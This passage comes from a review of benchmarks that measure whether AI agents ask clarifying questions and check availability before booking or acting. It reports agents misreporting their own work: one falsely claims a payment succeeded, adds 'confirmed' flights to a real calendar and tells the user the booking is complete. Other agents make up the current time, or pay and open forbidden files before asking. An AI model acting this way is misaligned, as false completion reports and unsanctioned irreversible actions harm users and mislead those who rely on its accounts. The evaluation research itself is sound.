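The questions in AM-Bench received no reply. An agent that asked for the goal and waited therefore usually counted as unfinished, even if asking was the right thing to do. To estimate what an answer would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the agent's average on the full version of the same task:

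$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

$J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked something and 0 if not, and $F$ is the average success of the same model and harness over its three full runs of that task. If an agent asked and failed, but succeeded in two of the three full runs, its score rises from 0 to 2/3. If it didn't ask, its score stays the same.

On this estimate, average success on the underspecified versions rises from 19.7% to 28.6%, which recovers only about 9 of the 57 points lost. The gain is small mainly because agents asked questions in 13.8% of runs. Success rises most for missing goals, from 12.5% to 36.6%, and agents also asked most often in those runs.

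The estimate is generous because it treats the answer as supplying everything that was missing and leaves out what the agent did before asking. An agent that opens a forbidden file and then asks for permission is scored as if it had asked first. The same would be true of a booking agent that paid before asking.

The count of questions also depends on a language model, GPT-5.5, which marked explicit requests for information or permission in the traces. The researchers audited its labels but report no error rate or measure of agreement between reviewers.

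AM-Bench has no labels like EgoUseBench's, so it doesn't show which successes were lucky. Some of the vague versions still contained useful hints, such as a tool whose name identified the primary data, and an agent that followed one wasn't simply guessing. Repeated runs offer indirect evidence of luck. With the full version, 85.0% of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts, and 67.0% succeeded all three times. With the goal missing, 23.8% succeeded at least once and only 3.4% all three times. Guessing would produce this pattern, but so would an agent that asks in one run and goes ahead without asking in the next.

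The two measures can also rank systems differently. On the underspecified tasks, agents in the Codex harness succeeded at least once in 36.1% of combinations, compared with 28.1% for NullClaw, but they succeeded all three times in 9.7%, compared with 12.1% for NullClaw.

### Whether the model or the harness mattered more

The model made more difference to success than the harness did. On the underspecified tasks, average success ranged from 13.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 24.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but only from 16.2% to 22.2% across the four harnesses.

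The asking rate varied more across harnesses than across models, almost entirely because of NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The standard deviation was 7.4 percentage points across harnesses and 3.9 across models. Without NullClaw, it was 0.9 points across harnesses and 2.7 across models.

NullClaw didn't make every model ask more, either. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs with NullClaw and 3.0% with OpenClaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often with OpenClaw (19.4%) than with NullClaw (10.5%). Huang and colleagues don't establish the cause. They ran Codex in a non-interactive mode with approval requests switched off, and they ran NullClaw without memory and confined to its own workspace. Settings like these could plausibly affect whether a model asks. A company that tests a booking model in one harness and releases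 it in another therefore can't assume the model will ask as often.

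## HiL-Bench and LHAW: counting the cost of unneeded questions

Agents in the NullClaw harness asked more often than the others, but that doesn't make them better. An agent that asks the customer about every detail of a booking has perfect question recall, because its questions include all the necessary ones. AppWorld-UL reports the precision of an agent's questions but leaves it out of the main score, and Cao and colleagues' count of customer messages doesn't separate necessary questions from pointless ones. To penalize over-asking, an evaluator has to combine missed questions and unnecessary ones in a single score or attach a penalty to each question.

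### Obstacles that appear after work has begun

The data company Scale AI released HiL-Bench in 2026. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, describes its 300 tasks. In half of them the agent must repair software, and in the other half it must answer a question by writing a database query. Human experts altered each task to create three to five blockers, which are gaps the agent can't close without asking. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions.

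In one task, the agent has to count "quick" pit stops, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. The agent can't tell from the question alone that the definition is missing, because the database or its documentation might supply it, so it has to start work before it can tell that it needs to ask. To confirm that blockers emerge this way, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions without any tools for inspecting the database. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%.

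HiL-Bench also makes lucky guesses rare. It excludes any blocker that an experienced developer could resolve with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection. It keeps a task only if the reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

The agent asks questions through a tool. A language model in the tool compares each question with the task's registered blockers and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". A question that is too broad gets no answer, and one that covers several blockers gets the answer for only one of them.

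### A score that falls with silence and with over-asking

The score, Ask-F1, combines precision and recall:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|Q_{\text{rel}}|}{|Q|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|B_{\text{addr}}|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{Precision} \cdot \text{Recall}}{\text{Precision} + \text{Recall}}$$

$Q$ is the set of questions the agent asked and $Q_{\text{rel}}$ the relevant ones among them. $B$ is the set of blockers and $B_{\text{addr}}$ those that a relevant question resolved. Here are three agents on a task with five blockers:

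| Agent | Questions | Relevant | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Precise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 80% | 88.9% |
| Asks fifty | 50 | 4 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |

For the third agent, which is the researchers' own example, the calculation is

$$\frac{2 \cdot 0.08 \cdot 0.80}{0.08 + 0.80} \approx 0.145$$

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. An ordinary average would give this agent 44%. The silent agent's precision is undefined (0/0), but since its recall is zero, the sensible score is 0.

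An agent could inflate its precision by rewording a question that had already worked, since each version would count as relevant. The agents don't seem to have done this. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task, of which 54%, or about 2.4, were relevant. It also resolved about 2.4 blockers per task, so nearly every relevant question resolved a new blocker.

The table gives results for three of the agents. The two success columns show the share of tasks that an agent passed at least once in three attempts.

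| Agent | Work | Success, told everything | Success, had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
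| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

On the database tasks, Claude and Gemini had almost the same recall, but Gemini asked 6.6 questions per task to Claude's 4.5. GPT-5.4's questions were as precise as Claude's, but it asked only 1.7 per task. These figures describe agents from early 2026, and all three models now have successors.

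Ask-F1 can't replace a measure of task success. On the software tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the three but the highest success rate. An agent must resolve every blocker to pass, so it fails if it misses a single necessary question. Asking a dozen unneeded questions lowers its precision but doesn't make it fail.

These success rates also overstate how often an agent succeeds in a single attempt, because they are a form of pass@k. If Claude had a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently, it would resolve all four in about 14% of single attempts. Given three attempts, it would resolve all four at least once about 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% it scored.

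### How LHAW decides whether a missing detail matters

Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so an agent never gets credit for recognizing that it has nothing to ask. LHAW, by Pu and colleagues, also at Scale AI, includes tasks that require no questions. It is an automatic three-step procedure for removing information from long tasks.

A language model first splits a complete instruction into segments and labels each as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. (In "Book a reasonable flight", one of the researchers' examples, the missing constraint is the budget.) It also estimates how critical each segment is and how easily an agent could guess it, using the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and ranks the segments by

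$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

A segment gets a priority of 1 if it is critical and impossible to guess, and 0 if an agent could easily guess it, however critical it is.

The procedure then deletes one or two segments. The researchers also tried replacing them with vague wording, which was sometimes harder for agents. An agent can make a confident wrong assumption about a phrase like "the file", but may notice the gap if the phrase is missing. The Lyon customer's "nothing too expensive" is vague in the same way.

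Finally, agents attempt the altered task several times without the missing information, and the procedure compares the states in which the runs ended:

- If every run fails, the missing detail is outcome-critical.
- If some runs succeed but the end states differ, it is divergent.
- If all runs reach the same successful end state, it is benign.

A deletion can also create a different but complete task. For example, "Find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", which an agent can do without asking. When all runs fail in the same way, an LLM judge checks whether this has happened, and the procedure discards the task if it has.

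The final collection has 285 altered tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. The tasks come from office work at a simulated software company, code repair, and a test of tool use called MCP-Atlas.

Running agents gives better evidence of which details matter than someone's opinion does, but the labels depend on which agents ran and how often. If agents guess a detail correctly 30% of the time, three runs will all fail about a third of the time, and the detail will look outcome-critical. For bookings, wrongly labeling a detail benign is more worrying. If every agent assumes three nights in Lyon and the stored answer is also three, the number of nights counts as benign, although the next customer may want two.

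### The gain from each question

As in AppWorld-UL, a simulated user answers only questions about the missing information. On the MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on all of the complete tasks (the researchers had selected tasks it could do). By the same measure, it succeeded on 47% of the altered tasks without asking and 78% when it could ask.

To measure efficiency, Pu and colleagues divide the gain in success rate by the total number of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 percentage points and asked 186 questions in 300 runs, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions, so it gained only 0.07 points per question. An LLM judge found unnecessary clarification in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained a question, and in 22% of Sonnet's.

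Used alone, this ratio favours agents that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on the office tasks, 0.24, but its success rate rose by only 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose by 7.1 points on the same tasks, with a gain per question of 0.08. An agent can have an excellent ratio if it asks one obvious question and skips the others it should ask, so evaluations have to report the total gain as well.

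The researchers also varied the information about the user's time in Sonnet's prompt. The gain here is in the average share of intermediate goals reached, not in the share of tasks fully completed.

| What the prompt added | Questions | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is doing other work but is available | 241 | 23.8 points |
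| The user is waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 points |

The gain per additional question fell quickly, which the averages don't show. The 62 additional questions between the first and second rows brought 6.6 points, but the next 80 brought only 2.3. Differences this small could partly be noise. Still, the agent seems to have favored its more useful questions when the user was busy, so a sentence in the prompt can move an agent along the trade-off between asking and guessing.

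### What carries over to bookings

The tasks in HiL-Bench and LHAW are mostly coding, database and office work, and neither benchmark is about travel or shopping. Some of their measures apply to booking agents better than others.

HiL-Bench reveals blockers during the task, which suits booking well. A hotel search may turn up only rooms with twin beds, or a cheap rate that doesn't allow cancellation, and the agent couldn't have asked about either at the start. LHAW's procedure would also work on any booking task with a known answer.

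A booking mistake can be harder to reverse than a wrong database query, which someone can usually correct and run again. A non-refundable fare for the wrong day, for example, may be a total loss. Ask-F1 counts every blocker equally, so missing a question about the travel date would lower the score as much as missing one about the seat. An evaluator of booking agents would need to weight the blockers differently.

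Customers also have less patience than colleagues. An engineer may accept four questions about a repair that would take hours, but someone booking a room expects to finish in a few minutes. Some of HiL-Bench's rules would discourage considerate behavior by a booking agent. If an agent asks about nights and price in one message, it gets credit for at most one of them. A request for confirmation, such as "€354 in all, shall I book?", would match no blocker and count as irrelevant because it seeks approval instead of missing information. An evaluator who used Ask-F1 for bookings should count the details requested, not the messages, and exclude required confirmations from the calculation.

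Many details missing from a booking request, such as whether the user wants travel insurance, are also easier to guess than those in HiL-Bench, which deliberately excludes guessable details. Agents would therefore succeed by luck more often on bookings, and a high success rate would be weaker evidence of how well they ask questions.

*Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some more direct evidence. It tested agents in 59 simulated environments, including shops and travel services, with users who behave badly in various ways. Leaving out essential details did the most harm. The average success rate of five leading commercial models fell from 42.9% with ideal users to 23.5% when users left out such details, compared with 38.1% when users were impatient and hostile. But the impatient users differ only in tone. They don't close the app after the third question, as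 a real customer might, so the test probably understates how much impatience lowers success rates.

Yang and colleagues trace some failures to agents that wait for the user when they could have worked out the answer from the earlier conversation. Other agents made the opposite mistake and changed records without looking anything up. An evaluator who only counts questions can't tell whether an agent that asks none has looked up the answer or guessed it.

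### When to look up and when to ask

*CAR-bench* tests this boundary directly. Kirmayr, Stappen and André (2026), in *CAR-bench*, simulate a car's voice assistant with 58 tools and 19 written rules. In 50 of its 240 tasks, the driver's request or the situation is ambiguous. Sometimes the assistant can settle the matter from information it has or can look up, and sometimes it has to ask. The policy gives an order of priority:

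1. the written rules
2. what the driver explicitly asked for
3. the driver's stored preferences
4. default rules
5. the situation, such as the state of the car
6. a question to the driver

If the driver says "close the window" and only one window is open, the assistant should close that one. If the driver's profile records a preference for the fastest route, the assistant shouldn't ask which route to take. But if the driver says "open the window" and nothing determines how far, the policy requires the assistant to ask rather than choose the most plausible of several valid options.

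A single unneeded question fails the run. This is much stricter than Ask-F1, and the stated reason is that questions can distract a driver. The rule is also fair because the policy specifies exactly which sources the assistant must try before it asks. The assistant must also make all the required lookups, so it can't pass by staying silent and guessing a preference it never read.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing 46% of these tasks in all three attempts. GPT-5 passed 68% at least once but only 36% all three times. Kirmayr and colleagues attribute about 90% of the GPT-5 failures they analysed to premature action. That category combines guessing with asking the driver before checking the available information, so it doesn't show which mistake was more common. The simulated driver also judges whether a question was unnecessary, and it sometimes makes mistakes. When GPT-5 attempted each of the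 50 ambiguous tasks five times, the simulated driver was the only cause of failure on four of them.

Looking things up has limits, however. In DiscoBench, the test of search agents from Tencent and Tsinghua University, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, divide long research questions into steps and make some steps ambiguous. At each step, the agent can search, ask the user or answer. The researchers compared what nine models did on a common set of 146 ambiguous steps:

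| Behaviour | Average share of steps passed |
|---|---|
| Search, then ask | 93.4% |
| Guess directly | 56.5% |
| Search repeatedly, then guess | 51.9% |

Repeated searching did worse than guessing for eight of the nine models. Tao and colleagues suggest that an agent which keeps searching has often already seen several candidates, but doesn't ask the user about what it's unsure of. More searching can find facts about each candidate, but it can't determine which one the user meant.

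The 4.6-point gap doesn't prove that more searching does harm, because each model chose its own behaviour and agents may have searched more on harder steps. Some of the averages also come from fewer than 30 steps, and the questions are mostly in Chinese. But asking led by about 37 points or more, and it led for every model. Differences in difficulty probably can't explain that.

Prompting agents to ask more questions helps on average, but not for every model. Across ten models, a warning about possible ambiguity raised the average share of correct final answers from 28.6% to 33.7%. With the same warning, Claude Opus 4.7 asked 1.05 questions per task instead of 0.58, but its share of correct answers fell by 0.9 points. The quality of questions is also a poor guide, because a model can score well on it while rarely asking. Without the warning, about 90% of Qwen3.6-Max's questions led to progress,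 but it asked only 0.07 per task.

### When a question is worth its cost

All of these tests depend on a trade-off that Pu and colleagues describe in words. An ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of getting it. They list three costs: the interruption, the delay, and the loss of trust when an agent asks too much. They leave the calculation for future work, but a simple version is easy to write down. If an answer would settle the matter completely, the agent should ask when

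$$p \cdot L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ is the loss if it acts on a wrong guess, and $c$ is the cost of the question. If the answer might leave some doubt, $p$ becomes the amount by which the answer would lower the probability of a mistake.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy a pair of running shoes for €90 but doesn't give a size. The agent estimates a 20% chance that its best guess is wrong. Asking costs the equivalent of €1, for the customer's time and the small chance that they give up. If the shop accepts returns for €6, guessing has an expected cost of 0.20 × €6 = €1.20, so asking is barely worth it. If the sale is final and the wrong size is useless to the customer, the expected cost is 0.20 × €90 = €18, and the agent should clearly ask.

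Now the agent opens the order history and finds that the customer's last three pairs were all the same size. This lowers the chance of a mistake to 3%. If returns are allowed, guessing costs €0.18 on average, so the agent should buy without asking. If the sale is final, guessing costs €2.70 on average, so the agent should still ask.

The lookup took almost no effort and made a large difference, which supports CAR-bench's order of priority. Reading ten more reviews of the shoes wouldn't change $p$, just as repeated searching didn't in DiscoBench. The same missing information calls for a question in one shop but not in the other, so an evaluator can't label a question necessary without considering what a mistake would cost.

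HiL-Bench contains a cruder version of this rule. When Elfeki and colleagues trained a small open model to ask better questions, they gave it 0.3 points for each question that hit a blocker and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. On those points alone, asking raises the expected score if the question has more than a one in four chance of hitting a blocker. A bonus for the share of blockers found lowers this threshold. Training raised the model's Ask-F1 on 30 new database tasks from 18% to 46%, and its success rate from 4% to 21%. But the threshold is the same whatever is at stake. In the shoe example, an agent should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 17% when the shoes can be returned, and above about 1% when they can't.

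The agent has to estimate $p$, and current agents often act as if it were close to zero. Even when they notice a problem, they don't always ask. In 8 of 20 HiL-Bench failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up on a database task, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, although it could have asked. The cost $c$ also varies, since a sixth question probably annoys a customer more than the first. Required approvals should stay outside the calculation, because an agent that is 99% sure the customer would agree to a payment still doesn't have the customer's agreement.

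An evaluator can apply the rule without trusting the agent's estimates by adding up the cost of its mistakes and questions. Suppose one agent asks five questions per order for the final-sale shoes and gets 1% of orders wrong, while another asks one question and gets 4% wrong. If a wrong order costs €90 and each question costs €1, the first agent costs the customer an average of €5.90 per order and the second €4.60. At €0.50 per question, the first costs €3.40 and the second €4.10. Which agent is better depends on the price of a question, so an evaluator should report the comparison at several prices.

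## ToolSandbox and Implicit Intelligence: checking availability before acting

An agent can learn what the customer wants by asking a clarifying question, but it has to check the booking system to learn whether the hotel has a room. The trace records each lookup with its arguments, its reply and usually the time, so code can detect an availability check more easily than a clarifying question or an approval, which are written in ordinary language.

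### Five conditions for a valid check

An availability check is valid for a particular booking if it meets five conditions:

1. It concerns the same item, such as the same hotel and room type.
2. It uses the same dates and quantity.
3. The agent had the reply before it called the booking tool.
4. The reply was still recent when the agent booked.
5. The agent respected the answer, booking only if the reply showed the item as available.

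A program can test all five:

```
def has_valid_check(trace, booking, max_age):
    checks = [r for r in trace.reads
              if r.asked_about(booking.item)
              and r.dates == booking.dates
              and r.quantity == booking.quantity
              and r.reply_time < booking.call_time]
    if not checks:
        return False
    last = max(checks, key=lambda r: r.reply_time)
    age = booking.call_time - last.reply_time
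    return age <= max_age and last.shows_available(booking.item)
```

The program finds the latest search before the booking for the same item, dates and quantity. The booking passes if that search is recent enough and its reply shows the item as available. The program identifies the item from the agent's query rather than the list of results, because a full hotel often doesn't appear in the list. It uses only the latest search because a booking shouldn't pass if the agent saw a free room at noon but found the hotel full five minutes later.

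Here is an invented trace to run it on:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent searches Porto for one room from 12 to 14 May. The Hotel Aster has one. |
| 10:02 | The customer picks the Aster but needs two rooms. |
| 10:03 | The agent searches the Aster for two rooms on those dates. It has them, for €440 in all. |
| 10:03 | The agent asks the customer to approve €440. |
| 10:21 | The customer says yes. |
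| 10:21 | The agent books two rooms at the Aster from 12 to 14 May. |

Suppose the evaluator allows a check to be ten minutes old. The 10:00 search doesn't count because it was for one room. The 10:03 search matches, but it is 18 minutes old, so the booking fails. The agent took care to search, ask and wait, but the check went out of date while the customer was deciding. It should have repeated the search after the customer said yes. If the repeated search had shown only one room left and the agent had booked two anyway, the booking would also have failed, because the agent ignored the result.

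The exact match on quantity is a little strict. A search that finds three free rooms also shows that two are free, so an evaluator could accept it. But if a search for three rooms finds nothing, the hotel might still have two.

### How ToolSandbox matches events to a trace

The rule above covers one booking and one search. A whole task has more steps, and only some of them have to come in a particular order. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to express this. The benchmark, built at Apple, has 1,032 test scenarios with 34 tools for everyday phone tasks such as sending messages, setting reminders and looking up the weather. None of the scenarios involves booking or buying anything, but the technique applies to booking and shopping too.

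Each scenario lists required events, which the researchers call milestones. In one, a user wants to send a text message while the phone's cellular service is off. The required events are:

- The phone's settings show cellular service as on.
- The agent calls the contact search with the right arguments.
- After both of these, the agent calls the message tool with the right arguments.
- After that call, the message database contains a message to the right number with roughly the expected text.

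The agent can search the contacts before or after it turns on the service, and it can take extra steps in between. All of these paths pass, but the agent loses credit if it skips the contact search.

A scenario can also list forbidden events, called "minefields". In one task, the agent needs the current time but has no tool for looking it up. It should say that it can't do the task, so the forbidden event is any call to the tool that calculates time differences. GPT-4 made up the current time, called the tool and scored 0.

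The score combines both kinds of event:

$$\text{score} = \left(\max_{f} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{sim}(v_i, f(v_i))\right) \times \mathbb{1}[\text{no forbidden event}]$$

Here $m$ is the number of required events, $v_i$ is one of them, and $f$ assigns each event to a turn in the trace. The similarity, sim, ranges from 0 to 1. The program tries all assignments that respect the required order and keeps the best one. The last factor is 0 if a forbidden event occurred and 1 otherwise. If an agent turns on the service and finds the contact but never sends the message, it scores 2/4, or 0.5.

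Averaging scores across events can hide a skipped availability check. If the required events for a booking are a search, a subsequent booking call, and a new reservation in the database, an agent that books without searching still scores 2/3. An evaluator who considers the check essential should report it separately or make booking without a check a forbidden event.

Two other features of ToolSandbox suit bookings well. A required event can use a value from an earlier tool's reply, so an evaluator could require the agent to book a room that its search returned. An evaluator can also test whether a database changed between two events, which could establish, for example, that the agent made no reservation between its search and the customer's approval.

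But ToolSandbox mostly tests whether an agent recovers from a problem, not whether it checks beforehand. In the published run of the text-message task, the agent tries to send the message, gets a connection error, turns on the service and tries again. The run still includes all the required events in the right order. Across the benchmark, only 16 required events are checks of whether cellular service or Wi-Fi is on, compared with 296 lookups of the current time and 168 contact searches.

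Some models save time by sending several tool calls at once. If one of those calls depends on another, ToolSandbox ensures that sending them together causes a conflict. On tasks that depend on the phone's settings, GPT-4 scored 69.2 out of 100 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, behind the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo (82.6) and Claude 3 Sonnet (84.5). Lu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' tendency to make dependent calls in parallel. These models are long out of date, but the same mistake would matter just as much in a booking. An agent that sends the search and the booking together can't have used the search results, so the rule above compares when the search reply arrived with when the agent made the booking call.

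Forbidden events can also reward an agent for doing nothing. Mistral 7B, a small model, averaged only 29.8 over the whole benchmark but scored 76.8 on the impossible tasks, because it rarely made the forbidden calls. GPT-4o had the best overall average, 73.0, but scored only 42.0 on the impossible tasks. Similarly, a test that only penalized unchecked bookings would give full marks to an agent that never booked anything.

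Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing the events takes detailed knowledge of the tools and many rounds of revision. They also leave mandatory confirmation to later work.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, developed the approach further. The benchmark simulates a phone with twelve apps, including one for shopping and one for ordering cabs. Like ToolSandbox, it lets independent steps come in any order, and it adds time windows for steps with a deadline. Its verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for an LLM judge alone. However, the verifier grades only write actions. To avoid prescribing how agents explore, the benchmark lets them look things up as much as they like. An agent can therefore also skip a lookup without losing credit. AgentPex looks for forbidden sequences of tool calls, but takes them from the agent's instructions,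 so it would not catch an agent that skipped a check the instructions don't mention.

### Requirements that nobody states

Customers rarely tell an agent to check that a room is free, because they assume it will. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), from the data company Labelbox, tests whether agents meet unstated requirements like this in 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. In 70 of them, the agent has to work out an unstated goal from the situation. Another 56 concern irreversible actions such as deleting files, 46 concern privacy, and 33 concern accessibility.

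Each scenario has a short request and a list of criteria that the agent can't see. For example, if a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, one criterion could be that the agent checked the backup status before it deleted any file. This is very close to an availability check, because it specifies a read action, a write action and their order.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the phone from a written description of the apps and their settings. The simulation lets wrong actions succeed, so if the agent deletes a file that has no backup, the file disappears and the agent gets an ordinary success message. This is the opposite of ToolSandbox's connection error, and it suits the test because the agent can't rely on an error message to reveal what it forgot. The agent also can't ask the user anything, so it can only find missing information by checking the phone.

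GPT-5.2 judges each criterion from the trace and the final state of the phone, and a scenario counts as passed only if the agent met all of them. GPT-5.2-pro did best among 16 models, passing 48.3% of scenarios, followed by GPT-5 with 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 39.5%. Agents met a much larger share of the individual criteria (72.7% on average for GPT-5.2-pro), so they often did most of a task correctly and missed one requirement. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, changing the pass rates of six models by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

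The scores depend heavily on how the researchers chose the scenarios. A language model kept revising each draft scenario until the agent attempting it failed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter then kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely. The 48.3% therefore compares models on deliberately tricky requests and doesn't estimate how often they miss something in everyday use. The judge belongs to the same family as the top-scoring model. The paper describes the judge's agreement with people as high but doesn't give a figure.

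### Looking before and after

The study's comparison of successful and failed runs is its most useful part for booking agents. Successful agents checked the current state before changing anything. For example, they opened the calendar before setting a reminder and read a file's details before archiving it. They also checked the effect afterwards, for instance by opening a preview after turning on captions.

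In one scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture. Most agents turned them on in the phone's settings, but the lecture was playing on an Apple TV in the room, which has its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash looked up where the sound was going before turning on captions there. The researchers found that agents skipped this lookup in 73% of scenarios that involved playing media on another device. The mistake resembles checking the wrong hotel, because the agent acts correctly on something the user didn't mean.

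Some agents also skipped checks before actions that are hard to undo. In one task, agents had to archive old documents, some of which had the status "pending legal". The agents could have read each file's status, but 68% didn't. Checks afterwards were no more common. Agents skipped the preview or a similar test in 71% of the scenarios about making media accessible.

These percentages come from 156 runs that met some criteria and failed others, so they describe how agents failed, not how often they skip checks in general. The link between looking first and succeeding is also partly built in, because if a criterion requires a lookup before a deletion, every successful run must contain one. The link is more informative where criteria depend only on the final state. For example, in one task, two people want to share a pair of AirPods, one each. GPT-5 read the audio settings, though no criterion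 required it to, found the balance far to one side and centred it. It didn't look again after its last action, but didn't need to, because the phone's reply confirmed that the podcast was playing on the correct pair.

### The flight that nobody confirmed

An agent needs to check a booking after making it, because a booking call can fail without an obvious sign. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent carried on after a payment apparently failed. The researchers, at the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore, were mainly studying how agents handle private data. One of their tasks was to book flights on a site called SkyTour and enter them in the user's calendar.

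The agent reached the payment page and clicked the "Pay" button. The browser tool's reply included a reminder to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see the message "Payment has been completed". No such message appears in the tool's output, and the next snapshot still showed the payment form and the button. The agent clicked something else, again without taking a snapshot, and said it could see the reservation details. It then created two events in a real Google Calendar, with flight numbers, times, a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete.

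The calendar entries made the mistake more serious than a false message alone would have been. A traveller who sees a confirmed flight in the calendar has no reason to book another, and may discover the mistake only at the airport. This is a single run, and Baek and colleagues don't report how often agents did the same. But it illustrates their advice to judge a run by what the tools returned rather than by the agent's account.

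An evaluator can turn this into a second rule. Before the agent tells the customer that it has booked, or takes any action that depends on the booking, the trace must contain a reply, from the booking call or a later one, that shows the reservation with the right item, dates and quantity. On a website, clicking "Pay" usually doesn't return these details, so the agent has to look at the next page or open the list of reservations. It shouldn't click "Pay" again to check, because that could charge the customer twice.

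### When the booking system refuses safely

Skipping an availability check often does no harm if the booking tool rejects unavailable items, as τ-bench's exchange tool does. The tool checks stock at the moment of purchase, which is better evidence than any earlier search. Failing an agent for not searching first would then penalize efficiency. AppWorld-UL's out-of-stock tasks don't prescribe how the agent discovers the problem.

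But a trip can still go wrong even if each tool safely refuses bookings it can't make. Suppose a customer wants a non-refundable flight to Porto for €180 and two nights at the Aster. The agent books the flight, then tries to book the hotel and gets an error because it is full. Both tools worked correctly, but the customer now has a flight they can't refund and no hotel room. When the parts of an order depend on each other, the agent should check that all of them are available before it commits to any.

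A skipped check can also waste the customer's time. If the agent asks the customer to approve a €440 booking at a full hotel, the customer considers an offer that doesn't exist and may stop looking elsewhere. Some systems put the request on a waiting list or leave it for someone at the hotel to answer later, instead of refusing it.

An evaluator can test how much a skipped availability check matters by using the booking tool to request a room at a full hotel. If the tool refuses without changing anything, and the task involves only one purchase, the evaluator can record the skipped check without failing the run. If the tool accepts the request, a skipped check should count as a failure even when the room was free, because the agent may book an unavailable room for the next customer.

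### When the answer goes out of date

Stock can also change after an agent checks it. Computer security researchers call this a "time of check to time of use" problem, in which a program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) applied the idea to language-model agents with a test called TOCTOU-Bench. They took 66 tasks from an existing benchmark with banking, travel and office settings, and labelled by hand the 56 in which a later tool call relied on something an earlier call had read. The labels show where a change could do harm, but not how often one did or whether any booking went wrong.

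The researchers then tried three remedies: rewriting the user's request, monitoring the agent's plans for risky pairs of calls, and fusing such pairs into a single tool. Fusing cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. With all three remedies in place, the share of runs containing the problem fell from 12% to 8%. That 12% is probably far too low. Hand labelling had found the problem in 55 of the agent's 66 original plans (83%), but the automatic monitor detected only 14% of the cases in the agent's plans. Since 14% of 83% is about 12%, the reported share seems to count only the cases the monitor caught.

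A gap of two seconds matters mainly when someone is trying to exploit it. For an ordinary booking, the wait for the customer's approval is much longer, and a fused tool can't include it. If rooms sell out at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the chance that a free room has gone after time $t$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If availability like the Aster's lasts ten hours on average, $\lambda$ is 0.1 per hour. The chance that the rooms have gone is about 0.005% after 1.77 seconds and 3% after the 18 minutes that the customer took to reply. An evaluator who wants to keep that chance below 1% should set the time limit at about six minutes. For a popular concert where a given pair of seats lasts a minute on average, the limit would be 0.6 seconds. No search by an agent is that recent, so only the booking tool can confirm whether the seats are free.

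A booking tool can reduce the problem by letting the agent send the approved terms with the booking ("two rooms, at most €440") and refusing if the price has risen or only one room is left. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, applies a similar principle. If an agent reads something at step 5 and uses it from memory at step 12, the system checks whether the information is still the same before the agent's work takes effect.

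If an evaluator running a simulated hotel used the exact time each room was sold instead of a time limit, luck would affect the score again. An agent that relied on a three-hour-old search would pass whenever nobody else had booked the room in the meantime.

### Tests in which the world changes during the run

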